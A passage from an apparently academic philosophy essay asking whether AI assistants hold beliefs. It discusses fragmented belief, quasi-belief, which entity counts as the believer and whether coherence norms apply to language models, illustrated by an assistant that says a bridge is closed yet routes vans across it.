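The measurements described earlier suggest that current models are far from contradicting themselves on every subject. When Graham and colleagues put clear questions to leading models 20 times each, the answers almost always agreed, and Smolin and Wilder could predict most of a capable model's answers about a case from a single number. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) thought that models' behaviour in games suggested the kind of planning that beliefs and desires produce, though they did not find the evidence decisive. The bets that Pal and colleagues recorded, which often went against a model's own stated probability, look more like a failure across a whole type of task. The narrowly trained models that gave incompatible accounts of themselves came nearer to conflict on every subject.

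Conflicting states also count against a believer only if the same believer holds all of them. Simon Goldstein argues, in a comment on a post by pauldfr, that each conversation is roughly its own agent. If so, a thousand conversations that disagreed with one another would be no more incoherent than a thousand people who disagreed. Even one conversation may contain no single believer. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that several language models may take part in producing one chatbot character, which leaves no single continuous mind behind it. If Birch is right, the assistant would lack beliefs even if it had never contradicted itself, because there is no one to have them.

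Lewis's writing on pain suggests another reason not to conclude too quickly that a system lacks a belief. He imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers instead of groaning. Lewis still counted the madman's state as pain, because that state plays the usual role of pain in people generally. By similar reasoning, a state of the assistant could be the belief that the bridge is closed even though it failed to guide this route, provided that states of the same kind rarely fail to guide routes in assistants of the same kind.

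A system might also have few beliefs for reasons unrelated to contradiction. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts the approach most favourable to language models and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states. Holism rules out a system with exactly one belief, but it allows a system to believe a great deal about roads and nothing about what it wants for itself.

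### In-between belief

There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the assistant believes that the bridge is closed. On Schwitzgebel's view, a belief is made up of a pattern of tendencies, and someone can have much of that pattern but lack the rest. Similarly, someone who talks freely among friends but hardly speaks at work is neither clearly an extravert nor clearly not one. Once we have described how they behave in each setting, there is nothing more to discover about whether they are "really" extraverted.

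One of Schwitzgebel's earlier papers describes a case much like the assistant's. A man learns that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but keeps driving towards it out of habit. If a passenger asked, he would say at once that it was closed. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply either that the man believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

This is different from being unsure. An assistant with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge was closed might say it didn't know, or suggest that the dispatcher phone ahead. The assistant in the example shows no doubt in either its answer or its route, so raising or lowering its credence would fit one better and the other worse.

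Not every failure to act makes an in-between case. The tendencies Schwitzgebel describes hold only when other things are equal, and he accepts that a paralysed person can believe something without being able to act on it. The assistant might have a similar excuse if its mapping tool accepted only a starting point and a destination. It could not have told the tool to avoid the bridge, so the route would reveal little about what it believed, though it could still have warned the dispatcher. If the tool had an option to exclude roads and the assistant didn't use it, the route would count against the belief.

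Representationalists may object that there is a definite fact about what the assistant believes, since a state representing the closure is either present or absent while it plans. But they also require the state to play the role of a belief, and a state can play only part of that role. It might lead the assistant to answer "closed" and warn about late deliveries, yet have no effect on the route. In that case, even knowing everything about the assistant's activations would not settle whether it has the belief.

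The middle answer applies to one belief at a time. The assistant could clearly believe that the depot is in the north of the city while being in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. Repairing its route planning would remove the uncertainty about whether it believes the bridge is closed, but not Schwitzgebel's doubt about whether something without conscious experience can fully believe anything.

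### Quasi-belief

People who want to predict what a model will do may not care whether it really believes anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that the bridge is closed. Interpretationists would call this a belief, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

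Quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as calling them "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. But a system can still be too erratic to have them. Chalmers considers the objection that language models are too erratic, and replies that a core of consistency is enough. He thinks current models have a large enough core to support many quasi-beliefs, but lack them on subjects where their behaviour is too inconsistent to interpret.

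This lets the assistant still count as having quasi-beliefs, but it may not have one about the bridge. It could quasi-believe that the parcel is going to the far bank and that the van is at the depot, and have no quasi-belief about whether the bridge is closed. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than the model or the hardware. An answer and a route from separate conversations would then belong to two quasi-agents, each of which could be consistent.

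Some critics reply that a state can partly resemble a belief without partly being one. They compare this to rationalisation. Someone who buys a car on impulse and then thinks up reasons for it may sound exactly like someone who weighed those reasons beforehand. But the reasons played no part in the purchase, so the similarity doesn't make the decision partly rational. If a model's quasi-beliefs resemble beliefs in this way, they could match beliefs closely in familiar situations and then diverge without warning. The courier firm could then infer little about its routes from a month of correct answers about closures.

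DeVita's related complaint, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that interpretationism itself attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Congdon questions how useful such attributions are. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which Congdon takes to show that they are predictions tied to a context rather than psychological states. On this view, it might be clearer to say that models predict and steer than that they believe and desire.

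The villain example is weaker than it looks, because actors also say things they don't believe, and an interpreter who knows about the instruction can treat the villain's lines as acting. When Sturgeon and colleagues lightly trained a model to speak as historical figures, the probe's readings for those figures' false claims hardly changed. The comparison with rationalisation is more troubling, but it is an objection to treating a quasi-belief as a partial belief, which Chalmers's definition doesn't do. The definition covers both a real belief and a good imitation, so the firm can't use it to tell which one it has. A core of consistency also doesn't show how far the consistency extends. To find out, the firm would have to mark other roads as closed, ask about them in different ways and see which routes changed.

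## Attributing both of two contradictory beliefs

Suppose the courier firm runs those tests and finds that the assistant always says the bridge is closed when asked, but always sends the van across it when someone wants a route to the far bank. It shows no doubt in either case. One explanation is that the assistant believes both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, and that each belief guides different behaviour. Philosophers call a mind like this fragmented. A fragment is a consistent part of a divided belief state that guides behaviour in some situations but not others.

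### Two human cases

David Lewis's own beliefs were once divided in this way. He believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* describes how someone who held them might behave. If you ask him on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the tracks. When he walks between the street and the tracks, he always walks at right angles to them.

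In another of Egan's cases, a friend was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house. The television was dead, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer, and noticed the mistake only when the computer wouldn't turn on. The friend knew that computers need electricity and would have said so if asked. But going upstairs was deliberate, not a reflex, and it made sense only for someone who expected the computer to work.

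### Why one set of beliefs is not enough

The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Many models of belief assign each person only one such map, either a single set of beliefs or a single credence in each claim, to explain everything the person deliberately does.

A little arithmetic shows why one map doesn't fit the assistant. Suppose it wants the parcel to arrive as soon as possible. Compared with the detour, crossing the bridge saves 20 minutes if the bridge is open and loses 40 if it is closed. If *p* is the assistant's credence that the bridge is closed, the number of minutes it can expect to save by crossing is:

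20(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 20 − 60*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below 1/3, so the route makes sense only if the assistant thinks the bridge is probably open. But to answer "closed" sincerely and confidently, the assistant needs a credence close to 1 that the bridge is closed.

The assistant probably did not change its mind between the answer and the route. Egan points out that a change of mind has to come from some plausible series of updates, and nothing the assistant read in between suggested that the bridge had reopened. If the dispatcher asked again afterwards, the assistant would say "closed" again.

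We could also keep a single set of beliefs and allow it to be inconsistent. Egan thinks this hardly helps, since it is unclear what actions would get someone what they wanted if the bridge were both open and closed. Lewis acted on one sensible picture of the town in some places and on a different sensible picture in others. He didn't pick directions at random or study unusual geometries, as someone might who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible.

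### Building a divided model

Egan takes up Seth Yalcin's suggestion that a believer is guided by an atlas rather than a single map. One page of Lewis's atlas shows the street and the tracks running east-west, and another shows them running north-south. Each page is consistent, and both show the street and the tracks as parallel, so that belief guides Lewis whichever page he uses.

Attributing both beliefs leaves out when the believer uses each one. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could say that each witness believes the culprit had a beard and also believes he had none, but that would miss the difference between them. Similarly, one AI assistant might say that a closed bridge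 is closed but send vans over it, while another says that the bridge is open but always sends vans the long way round. "It believes both" would describe the two assistants equally well, but only the first sends vans to the barrier.

The model therefore needs a rule for which fragment guides which behaviour. Elga and Rayo put this rule in an access table, where each row pairs a situation that calls for a choice with the information available in it. They compare this to a phone book, which contains all the names and numbers but makes it easy to find a number from a name and very slow to find a name from a number. Different rows can apply at the same moment. Egan borrows Robert Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives sincere but terrible advice, and imagines him advising his classmates during his own game. An assistant could likewise write "the bridge is closed" in the same message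 as a route across it.

We can use the table to predict what someone will do if we know what they want. Elga and Rayo's rule is that the rational act has the highest expected value given the credences in the current row. If the assistant's planning row contains a credence of 0.05 that the bridge is closed, crossing it saves an expected 17 minutes, whatever the answering row contains. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* develops this idea into a full decision theory, in which obvious logical truths become available as a person's attention shifts.

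The last component is a rule that specifies which evidence updates which fragment. Egan argues that if every new fact went onto every page, the pages would grow more alike, and it would be a mystery how anyone became divided. In one version of the power-cut case, the friend updated the page about the television but not the page about the computer.

If a month of requests bore it out, the model for the assistant might be:

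| Task | Information available | What updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about roads | The bridge is closed. The address is on the far bank. | Notices and messages from the dispatcher |
| Planning routes | The bridge is open. The address is on the far bank. | Changes to the road map |

The firm can check the last column. A second notice should not change the routes, but marking the closure on the map should.

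It may be a mistake, however, to list a belief about the bridge in the planning row. The assistant might have no view about the bridge while it plans, and treat every road as usable unless the map marks it as closed. It would then have one belief that it failed to use, not two contradictory beliefs. Access tables can represent such gaps. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H.

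Information that appears in a row of the table may still not be a belief. Elga and Rayo would attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of what people would expect from someone who had it. If "closed" also led the assistant to warn customers about delays, while "open" affected only its routes, there would be a stronger case for attributing "closed". Where there isn't a good case for attributing either belief, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recommends describing the pattern in detail without ascribing or denying either.

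### Whether fragments can explain anything

An interpreter who posits enough fragments can fit any behaviour. If the assistant said "closed" on Monday and "open" on Tuesday, we could give it a Monday fragment and a Tuesday fragment. If it answered at random all month, we could match every answer by positing one fragment per request, but this wouldn't help us predict the next month's answers. Egan considers finding a constraint that prevents this an open and urgent problem.

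*Against fragmentation*, by Norby, argues that positing even a few fragments explains nothing. Defenders of fragments might propose the trivially true law that you tend to act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. It is trivial because a fragment's being active just means that it guides what you do. Psychologists might discover the conditions under which particular beliefs affect behavior, but Norby thinks those discoveries would explain the behavior without any need for fragments.

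A more modest law is that if you believe something, you will act as if it were true in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of merely accepting something, the attitude that Friedman and Duede worried a probe might detect instead of belief. If someone tells you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat," you might accept for the sake of the conversation that the tooth is gold, while knowing that it isn't.

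One reply to the charge of triviality ties fragments to how a mind actually stores information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose that human memory consists of separate stores. A contradiction within one store triggers revision, but a contradiction between stores need not. New information normally changes one store at a time. Several stores may hold copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to give up. Evidence about memory could refute any of these claims, so they are not trivial.

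Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, who gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next message said that it hadn't. After a ten-minute distraction, 90% of the people who had seen the correction still mentioned the paint or the gas when they answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Yet over 90% remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both the report and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. But the correction gave no other cause for the fire, so some people may have given the only explanation they had without believing it.

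Norby doubts that fragments will match any real divisions in memory. Your memories of octopuses and spiders probably belong to the same memory system, but a picture of an octopus can bring back your memories of octopuses without those of spiders. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves suspect that the truth is somewhere between separate stores and a single web of beliefs.

An AI system may have clearer divisions than a brain. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), such a system can keep information in its weights, its current context or an external memory. If the assistant's answers drew on a notice of the closure in its context and its routes drew on a map in an external store, the two fragments would correspond to real parts of the system. A single context has no such divisions, because a model can draw on every earlier token as it computes the next one. If the notice is in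 the context but doesn't affect the route, the model has failed to use information it could access. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could still call this a division, because they see no important difference between two stores that a mind can access only one at a time and one store that it can search only in part.

Another reply is to limit which beliefs an interpreter may attribute, without considering architecture. Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two very different creatures have the same information available for the same task, so they require a table with enough rows to account for as much of the behaviour as possible, but few enough to describe it systematically. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives three conditions for a divided belief. The best explanation of some of a person's actions must be that they believe something, the best explanation of other actions must be that they don't,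 and the difference must not be due to a change of mind. He adds that interpretations without fragments are usually better. Someone who claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak, for example, is more likely to be joking than to have a divided mind.

By these standards, one answer and one route don't justify attributing two fragments, because a slip would explain them just as well. If the answers followed the notices and the routes followed the map for a month, that would justify it, because a table with two rows would then summarise hundreds of responses and predict new ones. No short table would fit random answers. Looking for divisions in this way can also reveal none. Smolin and Wilder allowed for a second number behind each model's responses and found no sign of division, though their tasks gave little scope for it.

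Limits on interpretation are therefore a reply to the objection that fragments fit anything. They are a weaker reply to Norby's point about acceptance, because a short and accurate table could also describe someone following a map they knew to be wrong. The firm would still have to vary the stakes, as Friedman and Duede propose, for example by saying that the van is carrying urgent medical supplies.

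### When division is better than unity

Egan's *Seeing and believing* argues that a divided mind can be better than a united one, and not just excusable because people can't keep everything in view at once. Some of the ways people form beliefs are unreliable, and people may be unable to change them. If the resulting beliefs stay in one fragment, they guide less behaviour and lead to fewer false conclusions. If the assistant automatically accepts every notice it receives, and some are hoaxes, it might be safer for an unconfirmed notice to affect only a few of its tasks.

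A divided state can also respond better to the evidence than the unified state that would replace it. Suppose the evidence shows that the bridge is closed. An assistant that believes this when answering questions but has no view when planning does better than one that is convinced throughout that the bridge is open. Egan suggests that division may even be reasonable for someone who leaves a philosophy seminar persuaded that nothing causes anything. They could hold that conclusion in the seminar room and rely on their ordinary beliefs when playing billiards.

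Divided states are harder to rank. Egan thinks it is generally better for a well-supported claim to be available for more purposes, but counting the fragments that contain it doesn't measure this, because one fragment may guide a whole day's driving and another a single remark. It also matters whether information is available where it is needed. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need to recall the streets of New Brunswick, as long as they can recall those of Baltimore. A driver who could recall each city's streets only while in the other would be lost in both. The assistant's division looks bad in this way because the information about the closure is available for conversation but not for the one task that can send a van to a barrier.

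The ranking is more complicated when one mistake would do more harm than the other. Acting on a false belief that a predator is nearby usually does much less harm than acting on a false belief that there isn't one, so it can be better to act on the less likely possibility.

Egan leaves open whether having the wrong information accessible is a failure of rationality or of some other kind. Elga and Rayo's rule for action makes this question more important, because under that rule the assistant's route over the bridge is the rational choice given the credences in its planning row. Any irrationality must therefore lie in the state that produced the choice, which did not include the closure.

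There is also no settled account of how a divided state should change. The standard rules for updating credences assume a single set of credences, so they don't determine which fragments a notice should reach. When people notice that they have contradictory beliefs, some responses are clearly better than others. It is sensible to compare the evidence for each belief and drop the one with less support, and it would be absurd to infer every claim, though classical logic permits this from a contradiction. Egan doesn't know whether any general principle covers the cases in between.

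### Who the believer is

All of this assumes that the answer and the route come from one believer. If they come from two, their beliefs contradict each other, but neither believer need be incoherent. Suppose the morning dispatcher thinks the bridge is closed and the evening dispatcher thinks it is open. One of them is wrong, but each may have consistent beliefs. The firm's problem is that its staff don't talk to each other, and it would make no sense to accuse the evening dispatcher of self-contradiction.

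In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what holds the beliefs in a language model. One is the model, the network with its particular weights. They report three objections from Chalmers: a model is an abstract object that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The second objection is especially important in the bridge case. The assistant learned of the closure from that morning's notice, which didn't change its weights. At that moment, the same weights might be generating an answer that the bridge was open for another customer, who had supplied last week's notice. The weights might store a general belief, such as that vans can't cross closed bridges, but not the belief that this bridge is closed.

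Goldstein and Levinstein instead tend to ask about representation in the language model and about action in the chatbot built on it. A belief has to both represent something and guide action, so this division doesn't identify a single believer either. Looking to the hardware doesn't help, because one conversation may run on machines in several cities, and any of those machines may also run many other conversations.

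Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate for the believer is what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. On that view, the contradiction would belong to one believer if the dispatcher made both requests in one conversation, but there would be two believers if the firm's software opened a new context for each request.

Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript and the similarity of the weights connects one step of a conversation to the next. He calls the lasting character that users seem to meet a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model passes forward much more than words, because it computes each new token using stored results from its processing of every earlier one. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 connections to that earlier processing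 (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. A state that formed when the assistant read the notice could therefore feed directly into its planning. Birch could answer that the same weights would reproduce all of these numbers from the transcript, so they add no connection beyond the transcript and the weights. But the reply does show that later steps use the earlier processing, which is what one would want from a single believer.

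Some services switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers to identify the believer with the thread, the series of instances that successively carry on the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin identify the believer with the virtual instance and accept that a new model means a new mind. If a fast model answered the dispatcher and a slower one with a conflicting belief planned the route, Chalmers's view would attribute both beliefs to the thread, whereas Beckmann and Butlin's would treat the conflict as a disagreement between two instances.

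The believer could also be the character that a model portrays. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pre-training teaches a model a range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful "Assistant" with its own goals, beliefs and values. This character can appear in every conversation, so if it is the believer, an answer and a route could be incoherent even if they came from separate conversations. But *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* points out that two agents can express the same character while building up different memories. Training might give the character a commitment to honesty, but not a view about a bridge that closed this morning.

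Beckmann and Butlin therefore introduce two narrower candidates, a character tied to a single conversation and one tied to a particular model, and argue that neither is easy to dismiss. On the first view, a single conversation could contain two believers if the model changed character halfway through.

A model can also play a character without taking on the character's beliefs, a distinction that Sturgeon and colleagues set out to test. If the dispatcher asked for a story about a driver who thinks the bridge is open, the driver's belief would contradict the assistant's, but the assistant would not hold both beliefs, just as a novelist does not hold the beliefs of every character.

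*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures how stable a model's character is by repeatedly scoring its behaviour for a trait such as truthfulness. It defines a model as having the trait more consistently the closer those scores stay to one value. Truthfulness held steady over a conversation in some settings, but in others it matched that of the model's earlier statements. If an assistant told the truth about closures only after a run of true answers, there would be little reason to treat it as one lasting character.

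An interpreter can posit extra believers as easily as extra fragments within one believer. Positing a new believer for every awkward reply would remove every contradiction but predict nothing. Chalmers adds to this risk by treating coherence as one of the marks of the entity we are talking to, which makes any contradiction some evidence that there are two entities. If that evidence were always decisive, no believer could ever be incoherent. Beckmann and Butlin describe a more careful approach from Goldstein and Lederman, who look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs, without dividing the system too finely.

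By that standard, we have little reason to find two believers in a single conversation if the model, character and notice stay the same throughout. Any contradiction there belongs to one divided believer. Two separate contexts are more like two dispatchers, unless both use the same stored notes. If those notes recorded the closure and the assistant consulted them for both requests, we would have a better case for one believer that had the information and failed to use it.

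## Whether coherence norms apply to AI systems

Suppose that both of the dispatcher's requests came in one conversation, with the notice in context throughout, and that a single believer gave both the answer and the route. If that believer thinks both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, has it broken a rule? A person who thought both would have, but a pile of newspapers that disagree about the bridge would not, because different newspapers don't have to agree with each other.

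Coherence norms can govern full beliefs, credences (degrees of belief) or changes of belief. The best-known norm on full belief forbids believing both a claim and its negation. According to probabilism, credences ought to obey the laws of probability, so someone's credences in "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is not closed" should add up to 1. Norms on change govern how later beliefs should follow from earlier ones and new evidence, for example by Bayes' theorem.

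If the assistant represented the bridge as closed while answering and as open while planning, it could have violated only a norm about how beliefs change over time.

### From truthfulness to coherence

Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. A pre-trained model's job is to match its training text, which comes from the internet and is full of contradictions. If some pages say that a bridge is open and others say that it is closed, a model that reproduces the disagreement is doing its job. Requiring the model to be coherent would mean requiring it to match the text less well. People also learn from sources that disagree, but our beliefs are supposed to fit the world those sources describe rather than the sources themselves, and the world contains no contradictions.

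Fine-tuning can change the standard of correctness for a model's internal states to truth. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model that has them must fall short of that standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to be coherent, just as people ought to. On their view, a purely pre-trained model is arational, like a toaster, while a fine-tuned model can be irrational.

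The argument about pre-trained models needs a qualification, because contradictory text doesn't always call for incoherent credences. Incoherence tends to arise across several linked claims, as with Ana, Ben and Cara. Still, Hofweber and colleagues need only show that predicting text doesn't by itself require a model's credences to fit together as claims about a bridge.

The argument about fine-tuned models depends on what fine-tuning rewards. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, points out that the usual methods reward coherence only indirectly. Engineers choose sample answers that happen to be coherent, and raters mark down answers that contradict themselves or what the raters think is true. Neither practice does much to prevent contradictions between separate answers. One rater could approve the assistant's statement about the bridge, and another, who hadn't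 seen the notice, could approve a route that contradicts it because the route is clear and well presented.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière worries more generally that fine-tuning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness reinforces only shallow behavioural tendencies, which attackers can exploit by setting one of these aims against another. If training for truthfulness produced only a habit of sounding truthful, the model's internal states might never have acquired truth as their standard. But a shallow habit could also mean that the model is subject to the norm of truth and follows it badly, just as people who are honest only when it is convenient are still subject to norms of honesty. We can't decide between these readings from a model's lapses alone. We would also need to know which internal states the training selected and why.

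### The accuracy argument

For credences, there is a mathematical argument that incoherence is a mistake whatever the facts turn out to be. It starts from a way of scoring accuracy, the Brier score. For each claim, take the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = (truth value of *p* − cr(*p*))² + (truth value of not-*p* − cr(not-*p*))²

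A lower score is better. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the assistant has a credence of 0.70 that the bridge is closed and 0.60 that it is not. These add up to 1.30, which is 0.30 too much. Taking half of the excess off each gives 0.55 and 0.45.

| Credences in "closed" and "not closed" | Score if the bridge is closed | Score if the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
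| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.045 whether the bridge is open or closed, so the assistant could improve its accuracy without finding out anything about the bridge. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some other set obeys those laws and is more accurate whatever the world is like. Under the Brier score, no alternative to a coherent set of credences is more accurate in every case. Moving from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.70 and 0.30, for example, would improve the score to 0.18 if the bridge is closed, but worsen it to 0.98 if the bridge is open.

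Hofweber and colleagues argue that this reasoning applies to any language model that aims at truth, as it does to people. It doesn't apply to a model that aims only to match text, because such a model can meet that aim without being accurate about bridges.

The argument doesn't favour every coherent set of credences over every incoherent one. Credences of 0.10 and 0.90 are coherent, but if the bridge is closed they score 1.62, far worse than the incoherent pair's 0.45. An assistant that ignored the notice could have coherent credences that were badly wrong.

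The result also depends on squaring the differences. If we added the plain differences instead, both pairs in the table would score 0.90 if the bridge is closed and 1.10 if it is open, so the incoherent pair would be no worse. But plain differences are a poor way to score accuracy because they reward exaggeration. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim could expect the best score by reporting complete certainty, whereas with squared differences they could expect the best score by reporting 70%.

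### Falling short of an aim

The same calculation applies to the old satellite navigation unit. Suppose one screen showed a 70% chance that the bridge was closed and another showed a 60% chance that it was open. The unit is supposed to be accurate, and respective chances of 55% and 45% would be more accurate whether the bridge was open or closed. Yet we would call the unit faulty, not irrational. The calculation shows that a system falls short of an aim, but more is needed to show that it has broken a norm of rationality.

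Hofweber and colleagues would say that the unit has no beliefs, and that the norm comes from the nature of belief. But even a believer isn't irrational just for having a false belief. Someone who believes a convincing hoax may have reasoned perfectly well, even though the belief is defective by the standard of truth.

Incoherence differs from an ordinary error because the believer's own states guarantee that something is wrong. To find out that "the bridge is open" is false, the dispatcher needs to go to the river or hear from someone who has, but anyone can tell without that evidence that "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" aren't both true. This makes it more plausible that incoherence is a fault in thinking rather than bad luck. It is most plausible for a thinker that can compare its own beliefs. The navigation unit can't do this, but a language model can, at least when both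 claims are in its context.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) sets a stricter requirement. In its example, a lawyer who cites a case without checking it violates a norm on assertion, rather than merely making an error. The paper argues that norms require the capacity to treat some limits as fixed and to suspend processing when they would be crossed, and that systems built by optimisation can't respond to norms in this way. An assistant with this capacity would have stopped before it sent out the route. However, a norm can still apply to a person or system that can't respond to it at that moment. A driver who speeds because they are too distracted to notice the limit still breaks it. The comparison supports criticism of the assistant only if the assistant can respond to norms at other times, as the driver can.

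Someone who doubts that models have beliefs could treat coherence as a requirement on their developers. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) discusses the view that a language model is more like a database than an agent. If a database contains two contradictory entries, its developers are responsible for correcting them. On this view, the courier firm could still require a coherent assistant, just as it requires working brakes.

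### Failing at reason or succeeding at learning

Even if a coherence norm applies to a model, it is hard to tell whether the norm has any effect. A fine-tuned model was first trained to match contradictory text, and Hofweber and colleagues think it is still required to match that text. They see a conflict between this requirement and the coherence norm, which people don't seem to face. When such a model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have correctly learned the contradictions in its data.

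One could object that only truth, and not matching the training text, is a norm on the model's beliefs. Suppose a child grows up among relatives who contradict each other and absorbs all of their opinions. The upbringing explains the child's contradictory beliefs, but we wouldn't say the child has a competing obligation to agree with everyone. Similarly, once truth has become the standard for a model's beliefs, matching the training text might explain its contradictions without making them correct. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that the model's designers built it to match text, while nobody designed the child to match its relatives.

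Whichever description is better, it is still hard to tell which source a contradiction came from. Researchers can't feasibly settle this by checking the training text for consistency when that text is the text of the internet. Even for statements in a simple logical language, computer scientists know of no efficient way to check consistency that is guaranteed to work on every large set. Hofweber and colleagues therefore propose training new models on artificial text whose contradictions researchers control.

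The bridge case is a little easier. The closure was announced this morning, so the training text can't have contained contradictory reports of it. Old text might have taught the assistant to route vans over that bridge, but then its fault was failing to use new information, rather than copying a disagreement in its training text.

### Experiments with controlled text

Hase and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and defined links between some of them, so that where people studied, for example, affected their likely occupations. They wrote these facts as 204 million tokens of text in a simple artificial language. They stated each of 100,000 facts ten times, with the correct version appearing at least six times. The text also included sentences with "and", "or" and "not".

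They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, from scratch on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts. In each of 5,000 tests, they edited its weights to change a single fact and compared the results with the conclusions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same text and the same new fact. They could calculate those conclusions exactly because they had designed the artificial world.

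One edit changed the university that a woman named Grace Stone Coates had attended. In the artificial world, this made her most likely a politician rather than a Hollywood producer. The edited model gave the new university when asked where she had studied, but it didn't draw the conclusion about her occupation. Across the edits, the model gave the new fact correctly 100% of the time, but it answered linked questions correctly only 1% of the time when the edit should have changed the answer. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edits hadn't simply damaged the model.

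The model was incoherent even before the edits. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. Across four tests of logical coherence, the average error after editing ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. The largest was in the test that compared the probability the model gave a fact when completing a sentence with the probability it gave when judging whether the same sentence was true.

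Some of this incoherence may have come from learning the training text accurately. The simple statements in the text were sometimes wrong, but Hase and colleagues made the sentences with "not" always right, to help the model learn what "not" means. Suppose that 70% of the simple statements about where someone studied were right. A model that matched the text exactly would give the correct statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0. These add up to 0.7 instead of 1, so the test would count the model as incoherent for matching its text. The experiment was meant to remove the ambiguity but reproduced it on a small scale.

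Hofweber and colleagues summarise this line of work more favourably, reporting that the model's probabilities appeared to follow the degree of incoherence in the training text. They take this to suggest that rational norms are effective, but a system that only predicted text would show the same pattern. The model in the experiment had also only been pre-trained, so by their own argument no coherence norm applied to it. Its failure to draw conclusions is strong evidence against treating this kind of editing as a way to change a model's beliefs, but weak evidence about whether today's fine-tuned models are irrational.

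Betz and Richardson's earlier paper, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, confirmed that models can become inconsistent even when each text they learn from is consistent. But different texts could contradict each other, so this result doesn't isolate a failure of reason either.

In a later experiment, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction alone favours the truth. The models were trained on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some sets of problems and all followed a single false rule in others. Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution compared with every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies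 in its training text would give the correct solution 50%.

A model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the second figure being below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models up to 35 times larger showed the same contrast. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct solution got 55.6%. Krestnikov has also withdrawn an earlier claim that models favor the correct solution more strongly when the false rule is more complicated, so it isn't clear what produces the preference.

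These results bear on a suggestion from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, quoted by Queloz, that truths are connected to each other while lies don't fit in. If so, a model might find the truth by looking for what fits together. Krestnikov's models tended somewhat to reject errors that didn't fit together, but generally didn't tend to reject errors that did. Queloz describes how a detective can expose even a consistent set of lies, because it eventually conflicts with something the detective has independently established. Krestnikov's models had no independently established facts to check against. Coherence is more useful for finding the truth when some of a system's beliefs come from reliable sources, such as a notice from the highway authority.

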